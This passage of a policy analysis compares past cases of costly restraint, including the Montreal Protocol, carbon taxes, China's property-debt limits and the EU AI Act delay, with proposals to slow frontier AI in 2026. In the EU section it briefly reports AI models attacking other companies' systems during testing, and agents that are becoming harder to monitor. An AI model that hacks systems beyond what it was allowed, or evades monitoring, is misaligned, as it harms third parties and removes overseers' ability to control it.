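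The contrast is partly a result of how benefits were counted. The EPA counted skin cancers until the year 2165 and gave those distant benefits more weight than economists usually do. Sunstein notes that the benefits of climate action also rise steeply if the future gets more weight. In a reply to Sunstein, the environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He may be right about what the Senate should have decided, but Sunstein's explanation of its actual decision requires only that officials believed the costs were high and the benefits low.

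### Why the Montreal Protocol was easier to accept

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, called the theory speculative. But Americans could easily picture skin cancer, and they could live without aerosol sprays. They soon cut their purchases by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays.

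American producers therefore had a reason to look for substitutes for CFCs. In 1986, after making good progress, DuPont supported an international freeze. It wanted as many countries as possible to join so that factories elsewhere could not take over the trade. Britain, whose large producer depended on exports, resisted strict limits.

Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration disagreed about how strictly to limit CFCs. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the argument, because it found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than even industry's estimate of the cost. The final treaty required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. Substitutes were cheaper than expected, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

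Frontier AI has no substitute of this kind. Companies can keep selling their current models during a slowdown, but investors have paid for much more capable ones.

Two further provisions dealt with free riders. The first required members to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Kyoto had no trade penalties. The second gave poorer members extra time and money for new equipment, initially about $400 million. China and India had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Both joined after the rich countries agreed to pay.

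A ban on trade with non-members would be easier to apply to AI than to carbon dioxide, because only a few countries make the most advanced chips and treaty members could refuse to sell them to non-members. Fossil fuels, by contrast, come from dozens of countries, and almost every product takes energy to make.

The United States would increasingly have needed other countries' help to protect the ozone layer. The EPA projected that, without controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7 percent by 2050. American action alone would reduce the loss to 10.4 percent, and the treaty would reduce it to 1.9 percent. By 2100, the loss would be 50 percent without controls and 49 percent if only the United States acted. Acting alone would therefore have gained several decades, whereas an American AI slowdown might gain only about a year if the AI Futures Project is right about how fast China could catch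 up.

Some countries accepted Kyoto without making a sacrifice. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level after an economic collapse had already cut them by 30 percent. Germany's emissions had dropped sharply after reunification closed factories in the east. Canada had a harder target and left the treaty in 2011, when it was certain to miss that target. The countries that stayed in met their combined target, helped by the collapse of eastern European industry and the 2008 financial crisis. Sunstein, writing before the deadline, had expected the members as a group to fall well short.

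### Do governments keep a cost that voters can see?

The US Senate opposed the Kyoto Protocol over its expected cost. Carbon taxes show what happens once a government imposes a cost and people notice it on their bills.

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide and raised it every year, to €44.60 in 2018. It planned to reach about €86 by 2022. The next increase, in January 2019, was to be combined with a rise in diesel tax towards the rate on petrol. Together they would have added 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel, or €78 a year for a driver who used 1,200 litres. But oil prices had also risen, most of the extra tax money went into the general budget, and President Emmanuel Macron had just abolished most of the wealth tax. On 17 November 2018, nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country. Less than three weeks later, after riots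 in Paris, the government cancelled the increase. The carbon tax has stayed at €44.60 since then.

Canada tried to avoid this problem by giving the money back to households. In 2019 the federal government began charging for the carbon in fuel in provinces that had no adequate system of their own. The charge rose from C$20 a tonne to C$80 in 2024, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90 percent of the money, and a family of four in Ontario got C$1,120 a year. Parliament's budget officer found that most households received more than they paid directly, though some of them also lost a little income because the charge slowed the economy.

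Drivers saw the price every time they filled up, while the rebate arrived four times a year, and many people did not know what it was for. In 2023, under pressure from MPs in the Atlantic provinces, the government exempted home heating oil for three years. Voters elsewhere asked why their own fuel was not exempt. The Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax" and led the polls by a wide margin. Mark Carney, a former central banker who had long supported carbon pricing, became prime minister in March 2025. On his first day in office, he set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, four weeks before an election his party won. British Columbia scrapped its own consumer carbon tax on the same date, after 17 years.

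Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial plants. A plant pays only for emissions above a standard for its industry, and few voters see the bill. But a carbon price can be repealed even when it is charged to companies. Australia charged a few hundred large polluters for their carbon emissions from July 2012 and compensated households with tax cuts. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, blamed the charge for higher electricity bills and won the 2013 election. His government repealed the charge in July 2014.

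Sweden's carbon tax has lasted since 1991, even though drivers pay it at the pump. The government introduced it at about 250 kronor a tonne in a reform that greatly reduced income tax, and has since raised it to roughly six times that. Factories competing with foreign rivals paid a lower rate for many years. Many homes could switch from oil to heat pumps or to hot water piped from local plants, so people could avoid much of the tax and still keep warm. The tax has survived changes of government, although ministers cut another tax on petrol and diesel when prices jumped in 2022.

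The size of a carbon charge does not explain whether it survived. Sweden's is more than twice as high as the one that caused riots in France. Swedes got a large tax cut at the start and had other ways to heat their homes, while many French drivers lived too far from work to do without a car. An AI slowdown would not add a charge to anyone's fuel bill, but people would notice a fall in their pension funds. Politicians who opposed the slowdown could blame the government for that fall, as Abbott blamed the carbon charge for electricity prices.

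### America's position now

Later presidents avoided the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 on his own authority. He could do so because the agreement lets countries choose their own targets and sets no penalty for missing them. That also made it easy to leave. Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and that withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

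That same month Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. The Senate had approved the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new vote.

The Montreal Protocol was not on his list of organisations and treaties to leave. In 2022 the Senate had voted 69 to 27 to extend it to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. American chemical companies supported the change because they were already selling the replacements.

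## China: limits on property debt, and Beijing's position on slowing AI

France halted a rise in its carbon tax after protests, and Australia abolished its carbon tax after an election. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so they should find it easier to keep a policy that costs people money. In August 2020 they limited borrowing by property developers, whose industry supported more than a quarter of the economy. They let the largest developer fail and tolerated years of falling sales, but they began to loosen the limits within a year and a half. They have never offered to accept a similar loss to make AI safe.

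### Three limits on debt

Chinese developers usually sell flats before building them. For years, many used buyers' advance payments and new loans to buy land for the next project, which worked as long as sales kept growing. Officials believed the debt was feeding a price bubble and endangering the financial system, according to Caixin (2020). Some analysts thought officials also wanted banks to lend more to manufacturers and high-tech companies.

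On 20 August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry met large developers in Beijing and set out three limits on debt, which the press called the "three red lines". Twelve companies would try the limits first. Those companies had sold 28 percent of the country's new homes that year, according to Reuters (2020). Only 12 of the 50 largest developers met all three limits, according to a calculation in Yicai Global's *PBOC Asks 12 Property Developers to Submit Plans*.

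An imaginary developer shows how the limits worked. It has assets of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), including 6 billion in cash. It has borrowed 30 billion, including 12 billion due within a year. It has taken 10 billion in advance payments from buyers and owes 50 billion to suppliers and others. The remaining 10 billion of its assets belongs to its shareholders.

| Ratio | Limit | The developer's figure |
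|---|---|---|
| Liabilities to assets, leaving out advance payments | No more than 70 percent | 80 ÷ 90 = 89 percent |
| Debt minus cash, compared with shareholders' equity | No more than 100 percent | 24 ÷ 10 = 240 percent |
| Cash to debt due within a year | At least 100 percent | 6 ÷ 12 = 50 percent |

A developer that met all three limits could increase its debt by 15 percent a year, and each breach cut that allowance by five percentage points, according to finews.asia's *Top Chinese Developers Breach Beijing's «Red Lines» on Debt*. The developer in the example breaches all three, so it can't borrow beyond its present 30 billion yuan. If it met all three, it could borrow another 4.5 billion in a year.

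The company could meet the third limit by selling land or flats for 6 billion yuan, and the second by selling about 8 billion yuan more. The first is much harder, because it would have to sell over half its assets and pay off creditors with the proceeds, or raise 17 billion yuan from shareholders who have only 10 billion in the business. These sums are also based on sales at full price, which are unlikely when most of its competitors are selling too.

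The timing surprised investors, because China's economy was only just recovering from the pandemic. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2020), their concerns might be overstated. The government never issued an official text of the rules, and BloombergQuint's *What China’s Three Red Lines Mean for Property Firms* notes that some of the definitions were unclear. The government also didn't publish an estimate of the cost, so nobody outside it can tell what loss it expected.

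### Evergrande's default

Evergrande, one of the country's largest developers, breached all three limits in 2020. It offered discounts of up to 30 percent on its flats that September, and in the first half of 2021 it cut its borrowing from about 717 billion yuan to 572 billion. But its unpaid bills to suppliers and others grew by about 120 billion yuan over the same six months, so it had mostly shifted its debt rather than reduced it. Other companies moved loans off their balance sheets. In The Daily Star's *China’s property developers seek to dodge new rules with shift of debt*, sources at several developers described a rush to do so.

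In September 2021 Evergrande, which owed about $300 billion, missed interest payments on its dollar bonds, and in December the ratings agency Fitch declared it in default. The government made local officials finish many of its flats but did not rescue the company, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024. Two months later China's securities regulator found that Evergrande's main business had invented 564 billion yuan of revenue in 2019 and 2020. The regulators had been enforcing ratios calculated from false accounts. An AI regulator that relied on companies' own reports of their computing power could be misled in the same way.

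### What the slump cost

In August 2020, the month of the Beijing meeting, the economists Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang published *Peak China Housing*. They estimated that property accounted for 29 percent of China's output, including the steel, cement, furniture and services that go into building and selling homes. They calculated that a 20 percent fall in property activity would reduce output by 5 to 10 percent, even without a banking crisis.

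The fall was larger than that. The figures below come from China's National Bureau of Statistics, with growth as the bureau first reported it.

| Year | Sales of new property, trillion yuan | Building started, billion square metres | Economic growth, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 2022 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

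Investment in property fell by about a third between 2021 and 2024. On Rogoff and Yang's estimate, that should have left output 8 to 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The official figures suggest a much smaller loss. Growth averaged 4.4 percent from 2022 to 2024. If it would otherwise have stayed at its 2019 rate of 6 percent, the shortfall was about 1.6 points a year, and the pandemic caused part of that. Rapid growth in manufacturing and exports offset some of the loss from property, as did state-directed lending. But the official figures may be too high. The research firm Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

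Even the smaller shortfall adds up to nearly 5 percent of output over three years, more than twice the American loss in the IMF's harsher AI scenario.

Households bore much of the loss. A 2019 central bank survey found that housing made up 59 percent of urban families' assets, and prices of existing homes have since fallen by about a fifth, according to official figures. Families who had paid for unfinished flats were worse off, since they owed mortgages on homes they couldn't live in. Suppliers went unpaid and foreign bondholders lost most of their money. Local governments depend on selling land to developers, and their income from those sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024.

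### How much of the slump the rule caused

The pandemic explains little of the slump's timing. Monthly sales began to fall in July 2021, before the Shanghai lockdown of spring 2022, and kept falling for years after China dropped its COVID rules. The lockdowns did make 2022 worse, because people who feared for their jobs put off buying homes.

Overbuilding is a better explanation. Rogoff and Yang had argued before the slump that China already had about as much housing per person as far richer countries. A national survey found that about a fifth of urban homes were empty in 2017, and the population began to shrink in 2022. Sales would have had to fall eventually, whatever the regulators did.

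The three red lines probably determined when the fall came and how steep it was. Developers that needed new loans to finish old flats could no longer get them, buyers stopped trusting developers to finish anything, and the lost sales pushed more companies into default. Regulators added to the pressure on the last day of 2020 by capping the share of each bank's lending that could go to property, which restricted mortgages as well as loans to developers. By October 2023, the shortage of buyers mattered more than the limits on debt. Country Garden defaulted that month, although it had a better record on the debt ratios than Evergrande and Beijing had been trying to support developers for about a year.

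### How Beijing loosened the limits

Regulators first eased the limits within weeks of Evergrande's default. They wanted healthy developers to take over failing companies' projects, and in January 2022 Chinese media reported that loans for this purpose would not count towards the three ratios.

That summer, buyers at more than 300 unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. The government responded with about 200 billion yuan of special loans to complete the homes. On 11 November 2022, with sales down about a quarter from a year earlier, the central bank and the banking regulator issued a 16-point plan that let developers postpone repayments and gave banks longer to meet their own caps. In January 2023 the central bank promised to "improve" the three red lines for some large developers, and the press reported that those companies would get more time to comply. In May 2024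 the central bank offered 300 billion yuan for state firms to buy unsold flats. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that regulators no longer required developers to submit their ratios monthly.

Beijing enforced the limits against powerful companies and let them fail, which the American and European governments in the earlier cases seldom had to do. But it relented before developers were financially safe. Estates Gazette's *Half of China’s developers fall foul of Beijing’s three red lines* reports that 14 of the 30 largest still breached at least one limit in June 2021, and many later met none because they were insolvent. The government gave way when ordinary families began to organise, much as it dropped its COVID restrictions soon after the protests of November 2022. Chinese leaders can ignore shareholders for longer than an American president can, but they also worry about public protest.

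China's limits on property debt are in one respect a misleading precedent for slowing AI. Beijing wanted high-tech industry to grow in place of property, so shrinking the property industry served its economic plans as well as financial safety. Slowing AI would hurt one of the industries Beijing was counting on to replace property.

### What China has ordered on AI

China regulated chatbots earlier than the United States or the European Union. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, its rules on deepfakes in January 2023, and its Interim Measures for generative AI in August 2023. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching the service to the public. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025 companies have had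 to label text, images and sound made by AI. In January 2026 an amended cybersecurity law gave the state a general duty to monitor AI risks.

These rules are binding, and they have delayed products. But the Interim Measures exempt companies that build a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a far more dangerous system and use it for AI research without needing approval under the measures. By contrast, every option for slowing AI on the AI Futures Project's list restricts what happens inside the company.

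China has ambitious growth targets for AI. A 2017 plan calls for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced an "AI Plus" policy that aims for more than 70 percent use of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. An official who slowed the spread of AI would miss those targets, but a limit on training stronger models would conflict with them less.

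### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls by Amodei and other American executives to slow frontier AI. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that everyone should promote "open and inclusive development of AI", and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper its governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). He did not mention slowing down, though many outlets reported his answer as a rejection of a slowdown. The question also covered Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, which was probably what Guo meant by "confrontation".

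The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). It had some grounds for complaint, since Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on the chips China can buy. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wonders what cooperation on those terms would look like.

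China's own plan for governing AI is mostly about access. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*). At the BRICS summit in September, Xi Jinping promised to help set up an open-source AI community. If Chinese companies keep releasing models that anyone can download, a later slowdown would be harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have copies.

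### A channel for incidents

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI risk in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to American export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

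On 20 September 2026, in New York, the United States proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). The two governments reached an agreement during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese text, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments would hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. The text contains no limits on AI models or computing power.

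In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the channel would probably cover serious accidents, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

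Bessent wanted the dialogue to do somewhat more, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If both governments learned to measure the same dangers, they could later agree on a limit that both could check, but sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails.

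Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Xinhua report does not mention such an agreement. Even if both sides meant it, the agreement restricts only how armies use AI, and companies can still build stronger systems.

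Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The leaders' next chance to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

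### Would China exploit an American pause?

American opponents of a slowdown say that China would be a free rider, using it to take the lead. According to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, the Chinese government regulates AI strictly at home, backs faster development by companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek, and is unwilling to accept limits from abroad. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". They also have something to gain from a race. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations believes that China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up.

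Beijing might instead accept a slowdown because the Communist Party wants to keep control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security and critical infrastructure. The party already polices what chatbots say, so it has good reason to fear a system that nobody can control. Its handling of property also shows that it will damage a large industry when it thinks the alternative is worse. Unlike the limits on property debt, a pause in AI would not leave Chinese families paying for unfinished flats.

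However, Chen's warning was mainly about people misusing AI, which a government can fight with censorship and policing without slowing its laboratories. Xi's remark about human control is closer to Amodei's concern, but Xi did not commit to any action. Limiting property debt was also easier than slowing AI would be, because China could reduce the danger from its property developers' debts without Washington's help.

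China would also be reluctant to accept a simple freeze, because the United States has stronger models and far more advanced chips, and a freeze would keep China in second place. The United States could instead slow down first, and the two countries could agree on a common limit as the gap closed. American officials would hate this arrangement, and there is a risk that Chinese officials would break it.

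Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to slow AI, because neither it nor Washington has proposed that both countries do so. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted rules. A Chinese law requiring laboratories to report dangerous behaviour by unreleased models would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than its statements, because the incident channel can't work well without such a law and China could pass it alone.

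## The European Union: postponing its own AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers much more than China's AI rules, which mostly apply to what companies offer to the public. The Act also regulates AI used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. In July 2026, six days before the Act's largest set of duties was due to begin, the EU postponed those duties by 16 months. It kept its rules for the most advanced models and has since used them to question OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not told any company to slow down.

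### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classifies a system as high-risk if the system helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company must assess the software's risks, check the training data for bias, keep records, make sure that a person can overrule the software, and show that it is accurate.

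Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act does not limit how fast a company may build more powerful models.

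### What compliance would cost

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had an estimate of compliance costs before it proposed the law in 2021. A team led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, divided each duty for high-risk systems into tasks, estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied them by an average wage. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17 percent of the development cost. The largest costs were for accuracy and robustness, at about €10,700, and human oversight, at about €7,800. The Commission's estimate was €6,000 to €7,000, partly because it left out work that companies would do anyway.

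A company might also need a quality management system, meaning written procedures that control how it builds its products. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

That summer, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, published a much higher estimate. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller applied the 17 percent to all AI investment and calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the percentage applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The first correction alone reduces the estimate to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

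Mueller's estimate for small firms is more plausible. He warned that a company with sales of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, roughly the cost of the most expensive quality management system plus a year's maintenance. At a 10 percent profit margin, that would be 40 percent of its annual profit. CEPS pointed out that many firms already have such a system. Medical device makers do, but a start-up that sells recruitment software probably doesn't.

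Even €31 billion over five years would have been only about 0.04 percent of the EU's output, far less than the United States would lose in the IMF's harsher AI scenario. These estimates leave out products that companies delay or never launch in Europe, a loss much harder to measure.

### From "no pause" to a postponement

The EU changed the law because of concern that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He found that Europe needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year and that its many digital laws were holding back young technology companies. A year later he asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

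In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the rules, which he described as confusing. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no grace period or pause. By November France and Germany wanted the high-risk rules delayed by a year. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws.

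The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. The regulation was published on 24 July, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Companies that had bet on a delay therefore saved money compared with those that had already paid for much of the work to meet the August deadline.

| Rule | Original start | Start under the new law |
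|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes need labels | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
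| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the new law as a broad pause on AI regulation. The law adds a ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

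### Missing standards or economic pressure?

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but engineers need to know which tests to run and what counts as passing. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to supply those details by April 2025, and a company that followed them could presume that it complied with the law. The standards bodies missed the deadline and were still writing most of the standards when the Commission proposed the delay. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due by February 2026, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft when the new law came out in July.

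In June 2025, five months before the November proposal, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told ministers that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late.

Critics blamed economic pressure instead. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Digital Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history, though much of their criticism was about its changes to privacy law. The timing partly supports the critics. The standards were already overdue when Regnier ruled out a pause in July 2025, so their lateness alone can't explain why the Commission changed its position over the next four months. The Act also allowed the Commission to write technical specifications itself if the standards bodies failed to deliver, though this would have taken time too.

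The text of the law also supports this. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final law makes those two deadlines the start dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they now get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

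Some of the other changes were unrelated to standards. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists reducing the regulatory burden and solving implementation problems among the law's aims. The law also exempts AI in machinery from some overlapping rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which is not an authoritative source, attributes this exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

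Late standards made some delay hard to avoid, and economic pressure probably made it longer and led to other concessions. But the EU refused the companies' request to also delay the rules on general-purpose models. Refusing was easier because those rules mostly bind American companies, while the high-risk rules would have cost thousands of European firms money. The AI incidents of 2026 would also have made a delay for frontier models very hard to defend.

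The Commission expected its whole package of digital changes to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It did not do a full impact assessment, so it had no comparable estimate of the harm that biased recruitment or credit software might do in the extra 16 months.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the Commission, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for providers of these models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

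OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had attacked other companies' systems during testing. Officials said both companies reported the attacks before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material.

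In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for AI companies to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen later said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also suspected that some such warnings were marketing.

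On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had filed reports, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. When Virkkunen described these steps, the Office was still analysing the first answers, and she said only that investigations were possible.

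European regulators have had trouble examining AI models directly. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission is now building its own secure test facilities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November three campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to check companies' claims independently and to use every available penalty, including removal from the market.

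Removing a model from the European market would hurt its maker, but it would also cut off European customers, and the company could keep training stronger models in the United States. The Act mostly applies to models that companies sell or release in Europe and exempts research and development before that point. The EU could therefore make dangerous models less profitable, but it could not stop anyone from building them.

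### Has any European government backed a slowdown?

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has come closest to backing a slowdown. In a speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, she said the heads of the leading AI companies were right that it was time to slow down self-improving models. Reuters described this as support for a pause, but she promised only to invite the companies to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She also called for more European computing power in the same speech, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The two aims are compatible if Europe uses the computers to run existing models in hospitals and factories, but she proposed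 no rule against using them to train frontier models.

Germany's digital ministry had rejected a halt two days earlier, saying it was not "a viable option for Europe", according to Heine in *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA*. But the ministry took the warnings seriously and wanted international oversight that included the United States and China. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, compared some of the proposals to nuclear non-proliferation agreements. The British government wanted any new rules to address demonstrated risks.

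On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, joined the Commission in calling for mandatory tests before companies release frontier models. They also suggested an international body that could check compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Mandatory tests could delay a release, but the statement set no limit on training or on the speed of progress. France, the UK, the United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 9 November France issued its own *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promised common methods for evaluating models and managing their risks.

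Competitiveness came first on the agenda when the EU's 27 leaders held their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November. The physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton warned them about runaway AI and asked Europe to start work on global rules. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asked them for faster decisions and more money. Mistral sees American calls to slow down as a tactic to protect American companies' lead, according to Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*. A freeze would keep Mistral behind, as it would China, but a limit on only the strongest models would give the company time to catch up.

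The leaders called for faster adoption of AI and for control of its risks. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment to become technologically independent. But Europe's plan for seven giant AI data centres had stalled in a dispute over the next EU budget. President Macron said after the meeting that there was no time to lose, and on 3 December he again urged Europe to invest faster, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

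## US states: pausing data-centre construction

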